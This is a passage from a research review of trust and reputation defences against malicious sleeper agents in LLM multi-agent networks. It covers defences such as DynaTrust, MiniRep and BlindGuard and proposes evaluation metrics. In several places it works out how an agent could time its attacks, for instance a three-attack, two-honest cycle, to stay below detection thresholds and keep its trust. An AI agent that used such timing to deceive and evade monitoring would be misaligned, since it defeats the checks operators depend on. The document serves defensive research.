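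Akavipat and colleagues tested several ways for an attacker to time its attacks according to its chance of being chosen. With b = 100 and fast learning, the attacker never managed more than one attack. With b = 100 and slow learning, it attacked at most 7.1% of queries when it used two thresholds or a probabilistic rule. Its best strategy there was to keep its score high by behaving honestly most of the time. With b = 1, it could attack a substantial share of queries. The paper's conclusion that oscillation brings "little to no advantage" therefore holds only when the choice strongly favours high scores.

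The analysis also assumes that the honest candidate's score never changes, so it doesn't show what happens when honest agents make mistakes. With b = 100, an honest agent whose score fell to 0.85 would get less than 1% of the work if a malicious agent scored 0.90. The honest agent would then have few chances to raise its score, while the malicious agent could keep its work by behaving well.

In broader simulations, nodes joined and left the network, and 20% of them were malicious. Against the version of ReDS built on a system called Halo, attackers did the most damage by attacking about 60% of the time, which made 2.1% of lookups fail. At higher rates, they lost too many opportunities to attack. A test with only constant attackers would have missed this peak. Without ReDS, constant attacks made about 7% of lookups fail.

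An agent network can use this approach when several agents can do the same job, for instance by giving each coding task to the coder with the highest score. It doesn't work for the panel, because all five agents answer every question and a falling score only gradually reduces agent 5's share of the vote.

An attacker may also try to escape a bad score by leaving and returning under a new identity. Akavipat and colleagues suggest giving newcomers a score no higher than the lowest point an oscillating attacker would reach, so that leaving gains the attacker nothing. Li and colleagues' system instead gives a clean trust record to the fresh copy that replaces an isolated agent. This makes sense if the attacker corrupted only the old agent's memory. If the problem lay in the underlying model or the role instructions, the replacement would also be malicious, but its trust would be restored.

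A low trust score doesn't hinder an attacker if the other agents don't act on it. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026), five LLM agents negotiated over a series of projects while one secretly tried to prevent any deal. After each game, the agents reported good and bad conduct, and a Beta rule turned the reports into trust scores. These scores reliably identified the saboteur in every condition. But unless the agents were told how to use the scores, having them did not significantly improve outcomes. With instructions, the scores raised the agreement rate by up to 23 percentage points. An operator would do better to build the consequences of a low score into the system than to leave them to the agents' judgement.

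### Separate scores for separate kinds of reliability

A single score can also hide an attack by an agent that is polite, keeps to its role and cooperates with the others while giving them false information. Nipu and colleagues instead keep five scores, for factual reliability, behaviour, adherence to role, social accountability and compliance with institutional rules. A low score in one area also reduces the scores that depend on it, and the combined score gives most weight to the weakest area. The system checks the scores at every step and lets an agent use a sensitive tool only while the combined score and any specifically required scores are high enough. Nipu and colleagues prove that, for tools with a high enough threshold, good behaviour can't make up for a collapse in factual reliability.

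The design was tested in a numerical simulation with no LLMs. Each check was a random draw that passed with a set probability. The agent was about 90% reliable in every area until step 80, when its factual reliability fell to 30% while its behavioural reliability stayed at 93%. The penalty factor was 3 and the threshold was 0.55. Over 400 runs, the system withdrew access an average of 3.1 steps after the attack began. A system that checked only behaviour would never have withdrawn it.

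The long-run formula shows the advantage of separate scores. A separate score for factual reliability would settle at 0.125. If the system instead pooled equal numbers of checks from all five areas into one score, with the other three areas still at 90%, that score would settle at about 0.55, right at the threshold.

The 3.1 steps are less impressive than they seem because the combined score was probably already close to the threshold when the attack began. At step 80, the factual score would be about 0.75, and even if every later check failed, it would take about seven steps to fall below 0.55. The design may react quickly partly because it leaves honest agents little room for error, but the reported results don't include how often honest agents lose access.

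The simulation also assumes that the system has an informative check for each kind of reliability. For an LLM agent, the factual check may be the hardest to build, since it has to detect false information that the other agents might believe. The simulated attacker switches once and then fails 70% of its factual checks, far above the low, steady rate that a patient attacker would choose. If the attacker's factual reliability fell only to 80%, its factual score would settle at 0.57, just above the threshold, and only the stricter combined score could catch it.

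## Experiments with agents that turn malicious after earning trust

The calculations for the panel suggest that a patient attacker can misbehave fairly often and still keep its place. In experiments with LLM agents, the defence usually finds the malicious agents, removes them and restores the network's performance. Few of these experiments include a patient attacker, so the conflict with the calculations is smaller than it seems. Most of the malicious agents attack from the start, switch once or respond to a trigger, and they do nothing to protect their records.

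### A removal rule built for constant attackers

The defence in *To trust or not to trust* removed every malicious agent in its tests, but an agent could avoid removal by limiting how often it sends bad messages. A language model reads each message, and the defence measures the model's attention to it. Six small classifiers use these measurements to estimate whether the message is false, illogical, irrelevant, biased, unclear or badly written. The defence filters out flagged messages and keeps a record for each sender. It removes an agent if more than 80% of its messages over the last 20 queries were flagged.

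The main tests used small networks arranged as a chain, a tree or a complete graph, with four kinds of attack and four sets of questions. The filter caught 77% to 90% of malicious messages, but it also flagged 7% to 10% of messages on queries that the network answered correctly. The removal rule then caught all the malicious agents and no honest ones.

Adding removal to the filter helped greatly against an attack that rewrites messages so that the network refuses to do its task. On physics questions in a complete graph, this attack succeeded 94.6% of the time with no defence, 23.5% with the filter and 1.4% with both. Removal made almost no difference against an attack that inserts errors into an agent's messages. Under that attack, the network answered 74.5% of questions wrongly with no defence, 49.1% with the filter and 48.8% with both. Even without an attack, the defended network was wrong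 on 42.6%.

According to an appendix, the record would also expose an agent that behaves well at first, because "even short-term bursts of malicious activity can be identified". However, a footnote describes this part as a discussion and leaves new attacks to future work. The experiment cited for this claim used agents that attacked persistently.

The removal rule itself gives reason to doubt the claim. Suppose an agent sends one message per query. It could have 16 of its last 20 messages flagged and stay, because the rule requires more than 80%. An agent with a clean record that began attacking on every query would therefore last at least 17 queries. If the filter caught 85% of malicious messages and wrongly flagged 8% of honest ones, an agent that attacked on nine queries in ten would have about 77% of its messages flagged on average. It might still be removed after an unlucky run, but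 the rule is plainly designed for agents that attack nearly all the time.

The filter protects better against a sleeper agent because it evaluates each message without regard to the sender's reputation, so behaving well for a hundred queries doesn't help an agent get a malicious message through. But the filter misses between a tenth and a quarter of malicious messages, even when the attacker hasn't designed them to evade it.

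### Attacking on most tasks

*DART* (Kumal, Liu and Xu, 2026) tested agents that mix honest and malicious work. Its system gives each task to one agent, chosen partly by skill and reputation, and records the results on a blockchain so that nobody can alter an agent's history without being detected. In a simulation of 150 rounds, 19 honest agents worked alongside three malicious ones. The malicious agents behaved honestly until round 30. After that, one corrupted all of its outputs, another 70% and the third 60%.

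The system isolated them after 2, 11 and 20 rounds respectively, without removing any honest agents. The task success rate was 100% before the attack, 87.6% in rounds 30 to 64 and 99.8% afterwards. The system also stopped 99.3% of corrupted outputs from reaching later stages, mostly by verifying outputs before passing them on.

These agents may have had very little trust to exploit. At round 30, the agent that corrupted everything had a reputation of 0.50, the value every agent started with, while honest agents in an earlier experiment rose to between 0.75 and 0.80. If each round is the life cycle of a single task, as Kumal and colleagues describe it, 22 agents shared 29 tasks before the attack, or little more than one each. (The 99.3% figure would require well over 100 corrupted outputs, so there may have been more tasks, or the figure may combine several runs.) An agent with no record is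 easy to remove for its first bad outputs, so the experiment may have tested a defense against malicious newcomers rather than trusted insiders.

The rule for isolating agents uses an anomaly score, computed after each task:

anomaly = 0.30 × failure + 0.25 × (1 − quality) + 0.25 × (1 − verification) + 0.10 × skill mismatch + 0.10 × lateness.

Each quantity runs from 0 to 1. The system permanently isolates an agent when its average anomaly score over its last five tasks reaches 0.65. A completely failed output scores about 0.80 if the agent has the right skills and delivers on time, while a good output scores close to zero. Three failures in five tasks therefore average about 0.50 and four average about 0.65, so an agent with at least five tasks on record has to fail at least four of the last five to be isolated.

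The order of the attacks therefore matters as much as their number. An agent that attacks at random on 60% of tasks has a 34% chance of attacking at least four times in any given five tasks, so it will probably reach the threshold soon. An agent that repeated a cycle of three attacks and two honest tasks would also attack 60% of the time, but the rule would never isolate it, because no five consecutive tasks would contain more than three attacks. Kumal and colleagues did not test this kind of agent, but they acknowledge that an attacker who knew how the system worked could keep an agent below the threshold.

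Its reputation would still fall, but this would cost the agent little work. The system computes a suitability score for each agent,

suitability = λ₁ × match + λ₂ × reputation × match − λ₃ × workload,

and the chance of being chosen is proportional to e raised to that score. The three weights add up to 1. If they were equal and two idle agents each matched the task at 0.9, an agent with a reputation of zero would still be chosen 79% as often as one with a reputation of 0.8. Akavipat and colleagues found that oscillation lost its advantage only when the choice strongly favoured high scores, which is not the case here. In this design, isolation has to do most of the work of keeping tasks away from a malicious agent.

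An operator could make isolation stricter by lowering the threshold, but this can isolate honest agents. In a separate set of simulations, a threshold of 0.35 reduced the average delay before detection to 7.3 rounds, but the system wrongly isolated 13.2% of honest agents. At 0.55 or above, it isolated none of them, with delays of up to 15.7 rounds. A longer window would average out honest mistakes more reliably but slow detection. The delay rose from 6.1 rounds with a window of three tasks to 48 rounds with a window of 20.

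### Attacking when a trigger appears

The malicious agents in the DynaTrust experiments are closer to the usual idea of a sleeper agent. Li and colleagues tested DynaTrust on teams of coding agents, using four multi-agent frameworks and five models. Some of the agents were malicious, working honestly on ordinary programming tasks but sending harmful instructions or code when a trigger appeared. The tests mixed five programming tasks with each trigger task in random order, so the malicious agents attacked on about one task in six.

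The table gives the averages over all frameworks and models. "Zero trust" is a version that isolates an agent after a single failed check.

| Defence | Attacks stopped | Ordinary tasks completed | Ordinary tasks wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 85.4% | not applicable |
| Zero trust | 94.8% | 66.5% | 15.3% |
| DynaTrust | 92.4% | 84.9% | 2.2% |

Compared with zero trust, DynaTrust let through slightly more attacks but completed many more ordinary tasks. AgentShield (2025), which checks messages without considering the sender's history, stopped 48.7% of attacks. The DynaTrust paper states that DynaTrust stopped more than 86% in every setting, although one of the 20 results in its table is 85.4%. These figures exclude the roughly 7% of attacks that the underlying model refused by itself. They must be percentages of the remaining attacks, because in some settings the percentages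 stopped and refused add up to more than 100.

Much of this success doesn't depend on the trust score. Li and colleagues also ran their system without the component that updates trust from past conduct, leaving the checks on individual messages. Averaged over the 20 settings, this version stopped about 80% of attacks, compared with 92% for the full system. Updating trust was still useful, as it added about 12 percentage points and reduced the share of ordinary tasks wrongly flagged from about 7% to 2%.

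Those checks may have been tested on attacks that were easy to detect. Mistral-7B, a small model, wrote the malicious content using patterns from AdvBench, a collection of openly harmful requests. A compressed version of the same model did the first screening. A harmful instruction stands out in a conversation about code more than a subtle bug does, so the results may not carry over to an attacker whose bad messages look like ordinary mistakes. When Li and colleagues tested the components separately, the first screening stopped only about 7% of attacks and the jury of agents stopped about 41%. The paper doesn't explain why the two together did so much better than either alone.

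In the 100-turn case study, which included 20 attacks, the malicious coder's trust score dropped after each early attack and partly recovered during the honest work that followed. The score had fallen to 0.226 when the system isolated the agent at turn 69. The clean copy that replaced it had a score of about 0.95 by turns 70 to 72 and blocked a further attack at turn 89.

This coder attacked on 20% of turns, just above the 19% limit calculated for the panel, so its late isolation is roughly what those calculations would predict. The match may be a coincidence, because the real penalty factor is unknown. Still, testing an agent that attacked on 5% or 10% of turns would be more informative, because such an agent might never reach the threshold.

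A trusted sleeper agent could also do harm as a juror. DynaTrust chooses jurors partly for their high trust scores, and weights each vote by the juror's trust score multiplied by its stated confidence. A malicious juror with a trust score of 0.9 can claim to be certain and get a weight of 0.9, twice the weight of an honest juror with the same score who is 50% confident. This is similar to the weakness that Lee and colleagues found in CP-WBFT. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a coordinated group could control the vote in its own area of expertise, but they didn't test one.

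### One switch after a build-up

*MiniRep* tests attackers that wait until they have a good reputation before attacking. In its main tests, ten agents, three of them malicious, each propose an answer to the same question. The system chooses seven of the agents and combines their answers using weights. An agent's weight depends on its record on earlier questions and on the quality of its current answer. The system estimates that quality from how much the other agents agree with the answer and from the judgement of a small language model. It also limits the total weight of agents that run on the same model.

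In two of the seven attacks, malicious agents first build up a reputation. In the "on-off" attack, they behave well at first and then attack on every later question, so they switch only once. In the "adaptive" attack, only some of the malicious agents attack after the build-up. This is a third meaning of "adaptive", since the attacker need not know the defence or revise anything. The threat model lets the attacker choose when to start but doesn't specify what the attacker knows about the scoring.

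The paper reports results for these two attacks on 100 programming problems, with four choices of which agents were malicious. The figures are percentages of problems solved.

| Malicious agents | One switch: best rival method | One switch: MiniRep | Some attack: best rival method | Some attack: MiniRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher-ranked models | 78 | 81 | 81 | 81 |
| First random choice | 81 | 82 | 82 | 79 |
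| Second random choice | 79 | 82 | 80 | 83 |
| Lower-ranked models | 80 | 81 | 81 | 81 |

MiniRep beat every rival in five of the eight comparisons, tied for first in two and lost one. Measuring it against whichever rival did best in each comparison is a demanding standard. But with 100 problems, a difference of one percentage point is a single problem, and the paper notes that the differences were not tested for statistical significance.

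The attacks also did little damage, so a defence had little to prevent. Averaged over all seven attacks and every mix of models, the best rival score on these programming problems fell from 79.5% without an attack to 77.9% with one. Three malicious agents struggle to outvote seven honest ones, even after building up a reputation. Suppose votes were weighted by Beta score and the three malicious agents each scored 0.95, for a total of 2.85. Seven honest agents who agreed on an answer would lose only if their average score was below 0.41. A good reputation helps the attacker mainly when the honest agents are weak or divided.

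On competition mathematics, where honest agents disagree more, MiniRep had a larger lead. It answered 62.0% of questions correctly under attack, compared with 54.4% for the best rival. Without an attack, it led by about the same margin, 66.8% to 59.3%. MiniRep seems to be better at combining answers in general, and these averages don't show that it loses less accuracy to an attack than its rivals do.

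The tests left out the discussion between agents that is normally part of multi-agent debate. To compare the methods fairly, the researchers gave each method the same stored answers, so the agents never saw or responded to one another's reasons. A trusted agent's vote could carry extra weight, but the agent could not use arguments to change other agents' answers.

### When a trusted agent can persuade

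Persuasion is central to the work of Abedini and colleagues, who describe a debate with an equation that sociologists developed for human groups. In each round, an agent's new opinion is

γ × initial opinion + (1 − γ)α × current opinion + (1 − γ)(1 − α) × weighted average of its neighbours' opinions.

γ measures how strongly the agent holds to its initial opinion, and α measures how strongly it holds to its current one. The weights in the last term are the agent's trust in each neighbour and add up to 1. The equation closely matched the behaviour of LLM agents across several models and tasks, in both star networks and complete graphs. Abedini and colleagues prove that a single agent can dominate a network if it is stubborn and influential enough.

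In the equation, lowering an agent's trust weight reduces its influence but doesn't eliminate it. Suppose γ = 0.2 and α = 0.5, agents 1 to 4 on the panel start out certain of the right answer, and agent 5 always insists on the wrong one. If all agents trust their four neighbours equally, each honest agent ends up giving the wrong answer a probability of 33%. Reducing agent 5's weight from 0.25 to 0.05 lowers this to 9%.

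If the honest agents had no attachment to their initial opinions (γ = 0), agent 5 would eventually win them over completely at any weight above zero, and a lower weight would only delay this. The honest agents would be halfway to the wrong answer after about 5 rounds at a weight of 0.25 and about 27 rounds at 0.05. For agreeable agents, the defence therefore also depends on the debate ending soon.

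Abedini and colleagues' defence adjusts these weights according to how agents perform. They tested it against an adaptive attacker under three schedules. In the first, the network learns the weights during a warm-up period and then freezes them. In the second, it updates them on a random 20% of questions. The third combines a warm-up with these occasional updates. The attacker got past the defence, but the defence later recovered. The updates require questions with known answers, which an operator may not have for the network's actual work.

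Frozen weights are risky against a sleeper agent, because an agent that behaved well during the warm-up would keep its influence even if it later attacked. Occasional updates give the network a chance to correct that influence. If the agent attacked on every question, randomly checking 20% of questions would take five questions on average to catch an attack, with an 11% chance of missing the first ten. If it attacked on only one question in ten, the checks would catch an attack about once every 50 questions. If honest agents also made mistakes, one bad result in 50 questions would be weak evidence against the agent.

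The random choice of questions can serve as the secret key in Kerckhoffs's principle, because publishing the design doesn't reveal which questions will be chosen. This advantage would disappear if the questions with known answers looked different from the rest, since the agent could then answer those honestly and attack on the others.

### Attackers that never stop to recover

The table compares the switching patterns in the four studies that describe them in enough detail.

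| Study | Malicious agents | When they attack | Result | Important case not tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *To trust or not to trust* | One to three of four in the complete graph | Persistently | All removed in the tests of the removal rule | An honest period before the attack |
| Kumal and colleagues | 3 of 22 | From round 30, on 60%, 70% or 100% of tasks | All isolated within 20 rounds | Attacks timed to stay below the threshold |
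| Li and colleagues | Some of the coders | When a trigger appears, on about one task in six | 92.4% of attacks stopped | Much rarer attacks |
| *MiniRep* | 3 of 10 | On every question after a build-up | Best or joint best in seven of eight comparisons | A return to honest behaviour |

In two of the four studies, agents return to honest work after an attack. Kumal and colleagues' partly honest agents mix honest and malicious work at a fixed rate, and Li and colleagues' coders attack when a trigger arrives, so neither kind chooses when to return. None of the studies has an agent that attacks until its score is low, behaves well until the score recovers and then attacks again. They also don't test a regular cycle, which did best of the four patterns in Srivatsa and colleagues' 2005 simulations.

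This omission matters because only such an agent would test the recovery rules in several of the defences. MiniRep restricts an agent for three questions after it detects a suspicious answer, and also keeps longer records of quality and risk. Tests with an attacker that never stops can't show whether those records are enough once the restriction ends. MiniRep also borrows the idea of reacting quickly to recent bad behaviour from Srivatsa and colleagues, who designed it for attackers that repeatedly rebuild their reputations.

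Longer experiments would help, because an agent needs time to build up trust, lose it and recover, and an average means little unless the test includes several such cycles. MiniRep gives every agent 100 chances to act per dataset, one for each question. In Kumal and colleagues' simulation, if each round had one task, the average agent would get about seven tasks in all 150 rounds, barely enough to fill the five-task window once.

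Researchers could write these timing rules by hand, as in the panel example, or train an insider to find its own by rewarding it for the damage it does before anyone catches it.

### Earning trust in one place and spending it in another

An agent might also always be honest on one kind of task and use the trust it earns there to attack on another, rather than alternate within either. Most of the operator's data would come from the honest work, so the agent's record would look excellent, and the first sign of trouble might be a serious attack on a kind of task it had rarely done.

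Kumal and colleagues' system measures each of an agent's skills separately but gives the agent only one reputation. In their tests with honest agents, the reputations of agents working on operating-system tasks rose quickly from 0.50 to 0.80 because the tasks were predictable. Agents that answered questions from structured knowledge databases had occasional setbacks. A malicious agent with both skills could build its reputation on operating-system tasks and then attack when answering database questions, and the system would use the same 0.80 for both. DynaTrust has a similar weakness, since it selects jurors by expertise but gives each agent one trust score for everything it does.

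Separate reputations for each skill would prevent this transfer, but each would rest on less evidence. An agent with 100 past tasks spread evenly over ten skills would have only ten results for each, so one honest mistake would count for much more. A malicious agent would also be a newcomer again in every skill it hadn't yet used. Nipu and colleagues let a low score in one area reduce the others, which might help after the first attack but not before it.

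An isolated attacker may also come back under a new identity. Kumal and colleagues' system isolates agents permanently, but a newly registered agent starts with a reputation of 0.50. Because reputation has little effect on who gets each task, the newcomer would be chosen nearly as often as an equally skilled agent with a long, honest record. The system requires a deposit at registration, which could make returning expensive if isolated agents lost theirs. The attack simulation doesn't test this, since none of the three malicious agents tries to return.

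## What to measure when an attacker's behaviour changes over time

The panel's operator could count a defence against agent 5 as successful if it removed the agent, if the panel kept answering correctly, or if the total damage stayed small. Against an agent that attacks constantly, a defence that meets one of these criteria usually meets the others, because the agent can do no more damage once it is removed. When the agent alternates between attacking and behaving normally, a defence may meet some criteria but not others. It may remove the agent only after serious damage, or never remove it and still block most of its attacks.

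Suppose agent 5 takes part in 120 questions, attacks on 20 of them and makes the panel answer wrongly on 10. Its attack success rate is 50% per attempt and 8.3% per question. The rate per attempt measures how well the defence handles attacks, and the rate per question measures how often attacks make the panel answer wrongly. An attacker can lower the rate per question by attacking less often. If agent 5 attacked on only five questions and succeeded every time, the rate per question would fall to 4.2% while the rate per attempt rose to 100%.

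A third denominator is the number of agents. *Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which presents the detector XG-Guard, defines attack success as the proportion of agents that behave maliciously or incorrectly. If agent 5 misled one of the four honest agents and the other three outvoted them both, the rate among honest agents would be 25%, even though the panel gave the right answer.

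This definition also counts ordinary mistakes as successful attacks. In Pan and colleagues' tests on commonsense questions, G-Safeguard, which trains on labelled attacks, ranked every malicious agent above every honest one in three of the four topologies. The attack success rate after three rounds was still 18% to 20%. Some of that may be damage from the first round, but some is probably errors the network would have made anyway. Running the same questions without an attacker would show how much of the rate comes from such errors.

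Even results with the same name can be impossible to compare. Against poisoned memories from the PoisonRAG dataset, XG-Guard's average attack success rate over four topologies was 4.3% in Pan and colleagues' tests and 39.0% in *SAIGuard*. Both used GPT-4o-mini by default. The rates with no defence also differed, at 22% and 51%, so the two papers probably construct the attack or count successes differently.

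The table defines the main metrics. "Isolation" here includes any step that stops an agent from taking part.

| Metric | Definition | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | Successful attacks divided by attempts, tasks or agents | When the attacks succeeded |
| Success by round | Attack success after each exchange of messages within a task | Changes from one task to the next |
| Task accuracy | Share of tasks that the network completes correctly | Leaked data, outvoted attacks and honest agents removed needlessly |
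| Detection time | Tasks between an agent's first attack and its isolation | Malicious agents that the defence never isolates |
| False positive rate | Share of honest agents, or of harmless messages, that the defence flags | How false alarms build up over a long run |
| Share of tasks given to malicious agents | Tasks assigned to them divided by all tasks | How much each task matters |
| Harm before isolation | Total damage up to an agent's first isolation | Damage after the agent returns |
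| Harm per cycle | Damage between an agent's return and its next isolation | How often the cycle repeats |

Measuring attack success by round shows whether an attack spreads. Miao and colleagues tested the defence BlindGuard on agents running the small model Qwen3-8B, with randomly placed links and malicious prompts. With no defence, attack success rose from 41% in the first round to 75% in the third. With BlindGuard, it rose from 29% to 46%, so the first-round figure alone would have made the defence look considerably better. But all three rounds belong to one question, so the metric doesn't measure what an agent does on the next question.

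Average detection time can mislead when it covers only successful detections. If a defence isolated agent 5 after 10 questions in nine runs and never isolated it in a tenth run of 120 questions, the average would be 10, which leaves out the run where the agent had the most opportunity to do damage. A paper should therefore also report the share of malicious agents that the defence never caught. For an agent that rarely attacks, the number of attacks before isolation may be more informative than the number of tasks.

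The share of tasks given to malicious agents is a useful measure when a network chooses which agent does each task. Kumal and colleagues' simulation had 3 malicious agents among 22, so a system that ignored reputation would give them about 14% of the tasks if all the agents were equally suitable. On the panel, agent 5's share of the total vote is a better measure because every agent answers every question.

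### Two defences with the same average

Suppose agent 5 attacks on every sixth of 120 questions, for a total of 20 attacks. Defence A lets the first ten attacks succeed and blocks the rest. Defence B lets every second attack succeed. Under both defences, the attack success rate is 50% per attempt and 8.3% per question, and task accuracy is 91.7% if the panel makes no other mistakes.

| Questions | Attacks | Successes under A | Successes under B |
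|---|---|---|---|
| 1–30 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| 31–60 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| 61–90 | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| 91–120 | 5 | 0 | 2 |

Measuring attack success over successive blocks of questions shows that Defence A learned to stop the attack and Defence B did not. Which defence looks better depends on the length of the test. After 60 questions, A would have allowed ten successes and B only five. If both continued in the same way up to 240 questions, A would still have allowed ten, but B would have allowed 20. An operator who runs the panel for a single afternoon might reasonably prefer B, while one who runs it for a year should prefer A.

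These counts don't measure how much harm each success causes. Where stakes vary, as with the payment questions, it makes sense to report the total losses from successful attacks in each block alongside the count.

### Harm before isolation and after readmission

A fast detector can still act too late if it judges agents by what they have already written or done. *SAIGuard* makes this objection to BlindGuard, XG-Guard and similar systems. If an agent leaks private data through a tool, isolating it afterwards doesn't recover the data. SAIGuard instead estimates how an incoming message would affect the network before the agents act on it. If the estimate looks abnormal, it blocks the message or asks the sender to rewrite it.

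*SAIGuard* also argues that isolating an agent makes the network less useful, because the other agents lose its contributions. In its tests on attacks through tools, the network's task accuracy was 88% with SAIGuard, 68% with XG-Guard and 40% with no defence. The result doesn't show how much of the gain came from keeping agents in place, since SAIGuard also let fewer of these attacks succeed (10% against 18%). Still, it is a good reason to report accuracy alongside the number of agents removed.

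When an isolated agent can return, the first isolation no longer ends the damage. If the agent causes harm H in each cycle, stays active for A tasks and then sits out for R tasks,

long-run harm per task = H / (A + R).

Suppose agent 5 makes three successful attacks over 30 questions, is isolated for 10, then returns and repeats the cycle. It would make nine successful attacks in 120 questions. Isolating it for 30 questions instead of 10 would reduce that to six, even though detection time and harm per cycle would stay the same. A test that stopped at the first isolation would record three successful attacks in both cases.

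The change in harm from one cycle to the next can also suggest whether the defence remembers an agent's past behaviour. If agent 5 succeeded three times in its first cycle, twice in its second and once in its third, the defence would probably be using the agent's earlier record. If it succeeded three times in every cycle, the defence might not be carrying that record over. The second pattern is a particular concern for DynaTrust, which gives each replacement agent a clean trust record.

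Oscillation also makes the false positive rate ambiguous. If the audit flags agent 5 on a question that the agent answers honestly, the flag correctly identifies a malicious agent but is a false alarm about its conduct on that question. A paper could count such a flag either way, but it should say which, because the distinction affects both the defence's apparent accuracy and the evidence in the trust score.

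A short test can also hide the false alarms that accumulate for honest agents. If the false alarm rate is 2% per question, an honest agent has about a 10% chance of at least one false alarm over five questions and a 91% chance over 120.

### Knowing how many agents to remove

In Miao and colleagues' main tests, exactly three agents are malicious, and BlindGuard cuts off the three agents with the highest anomaly scores. An appendix confirms that they set the number of agents cut off to match the number of malicious ones. They used a fixed number because some rival detectors gave nearly every agent a high score and would otherwise have shut down the whole conversation.

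Pan and colleagues give XG-Guard the same budget of three. They don't state how many attackers they use, but they follow the settings of the earlier studies, which *SAIGuard* reports as eight agents and three attack instances.

When a detector must flag exactly as many agents as there are attackers, it only has to rank agents correctly, not decide whether anyone is attacking. It also flags exactly one honest agent for each attacker it misses, so the test can't reveal a defence that catches every attacker by flagging too many agents.

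Both papers measure the ranking by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen malicious agent gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen honest one. AUC is undefined for a question on which no agent attacks, because there is no malicious behaviour to rank. A better ranking doesn't always reduce harm. On commonsense questions with randomly placed links, XG-Guard had an AUC of 91% and BlindGuard 75%, but attack success after three rounds was 25% for both.

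Miao and colleagues also tested BlindGuard with a budget of two removals. The undefended results match those for their general-knowledge questions, where attack success after three rounds averaged 38% over the four topologies. BlindGuard lowered this to 22% with a budget of three and 28% with a budget of two. Two removals always left at least one of the three attackers in place, so about a third of the benefit disappeared.

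An oscillating attacker would usually create the opposite problem. Suppose each of the three malicious agents in a network of eight attacks independently on a quarter of the questions. All three would attack together on only 1.6% of questions, and none would attack on 42%. A detector with a budget of three would still remove three agents every time, so when only one agent attacked, it would remove at least two that had behaved honestly.

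Task accuracy may not reveal that a defence is removing honest agents. When Miao and colleagues ran BlindGuard without any attack, accuracy stayed between 88% and 90% on one set of questions, where the undefended network scored 90%, and at 100% on another. If BlindGuard used its fixed budget in these runs, it removed three honest agents on every question, and the remaining agents could evidently answer without them. They might not manage on a task where each agent had different information or tools.

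A detector that uses a threshold instead of a fixed budget doesn't have to remove any agents. Miao and colleagues tested a version that flags every agent with an anomaly score of at least 0.5. In five of eight comparisons, the attack success rate was at most two percentage points higher than with the fixed-budget version. In the other three it was five to six points higher, reaching 16% instead of 9% in one star network. The results are useful to an operator who doesn't know how many attackers there are, but the results table omits how many honest agents the threshold version flagged.

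SAIGuard also uses thresholds, set from normal conversations. Its false alarms could become more frequent as a network grows, because a single unusual score triggers a closer check. If the scores were independent and normally distributed, each would exceed its threshold about 0.13% of the time. Scoring eight agents and the network as a whole would then give a false alarm 1.2% of the time, rising to about 10% with 80 agents. *SAIGuard* tests networks of up to 80 agents, but its main scaling results give only attack success, which wouldn't show such an increase.

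The fixed budget also weakens a test of collusion in which one malicious agent writes something irrelevant to distract BlindGuard from its two partners. BlindGuard has three removals, so it can spend one on the distracting agent and still have two for the partners. The tactic would be much more dangerous if the operator had allowed only one removal.

### Why a short test can't reveal oscillation

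BlindGuard and XG-Guard evaluate the messages in one conversation, and each test conversation concerns one question, so an agent's behaviour on earlier questions doesn't affect its anomaly score on the next. Shuffling the questions would therefore leave the average results unchanged, whether the attacks came in a burst, at regular intervals or at random. Such a test can measure how well a detector handles each attack, but it can't show how an agent gains trust, exploits it and regains it.

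The gap extends beyond these two detectors. In a review of 116 papers, Chu found no benchmark for attacks that build up across sessions or stay dormant until triggered. One person classified all the papers, which makes the count less certain. Chu's categories also don't fit an oscillating insider neatly. The cross-session category requires the attacker to write something into memory, whereas an agent on a fixed cycle only has to behave differently on different questions.

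Longer tests would still be misleading if the attacker never adapted. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, argue that a fixed set of attacks measures resistance only to those attacks, which readers mistake for resistance to attackers in general. They cite Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 on coding tasks, where hidden instructions succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, the last figure would be about 99%, so some situations were probably much harder to attack than others. A single average would hide that difference.

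Miao and colleagues tested an attack designed to make malicious answers resemble honest ones. Its success rate averaged 23% over four topologies, slightly below the original attack's 25%, so it was probably weak, like Rassul and Rashid's. The attack was also a single rewritten prompt, so the test covers an attacker who knows about the defence, but not one who refines the attack over repeated attempts.

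Tests on single agents also leave out the influence agents have on one another. In a pilot study with six agents, *SAIGuard* compared the numerical representations of a normal run and an attacked one. No agent's state differed by more than 3%, but the state of the whole network differed by 52%. The 52% figure may partly reflect how the paper combines the states, since a relative difference grows when the normal value is small. Even so, the result is a reason to test the whole network.

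### The cost of longer tests

Short, fixed tests are useful because they need few resources, other researchers can repeat them exactly, and every defence faces the same attacks. When an attacker responds to each defence, the test changes each time, so a defence's poor result may be due to a strong attack or an unlucky run.

Narisetty and colleagues' experiment shows how quickly the compute required rises, even for a single agent. They tested Progent, which checks each tool call against a policy. It reduced attack success from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack aimed at the model that writes the policy succeeded only 2.6% of the time. But Progent needed about 15 times as many model calls per task. The researchers used only eight user tasks from each of three groups and dropped a fourth group because the agent kept running in long loops.

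Their results varied little over three runs, but all three used the same tasks and a setting that removes most of the model's randomness, so the small variation is weak evidence of what would happen on other tasks. One of the three groups had no successful attacks even without Progent, so it couldn't help compare defences. The authors work for a company that builds agent-security tools, and they describe the results as preliminary.

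Longer tests with simple timing rules may be practical. Miao and colleagues report that three rounds of discussion took 0.56 minutes per question with BlindGuard. At that speed, a run of 120 questions would take 67 minutes, and testing ten timing rules five times each would take 56 hours, or less if run in parallel. An attacker that revised its attack 15 times, as in the SecMAS experiments, could increase this to 35 days. Running time is therefore a much better reason for leaving out iterative attackers than for leaving out oscillating ones.

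Researchers could also test timing rules on the trust score alone, using simulated audit labels, and then run only the most damaging rules with real agents. This would save compute, but the simulation would miss any effect of the agents' conversation on the labels. To make the full runs repeatable, researchers could publish the switching rule, the random seeds and a record of every label and removal, without publishing the malicious messages.

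### What a paper should report

The minimum below is based on the problems described above and is not an established standard. The example entries describe agent 5 in the 120-question test, with assumed values for its knowledge, the audit errors and the number of repeats.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
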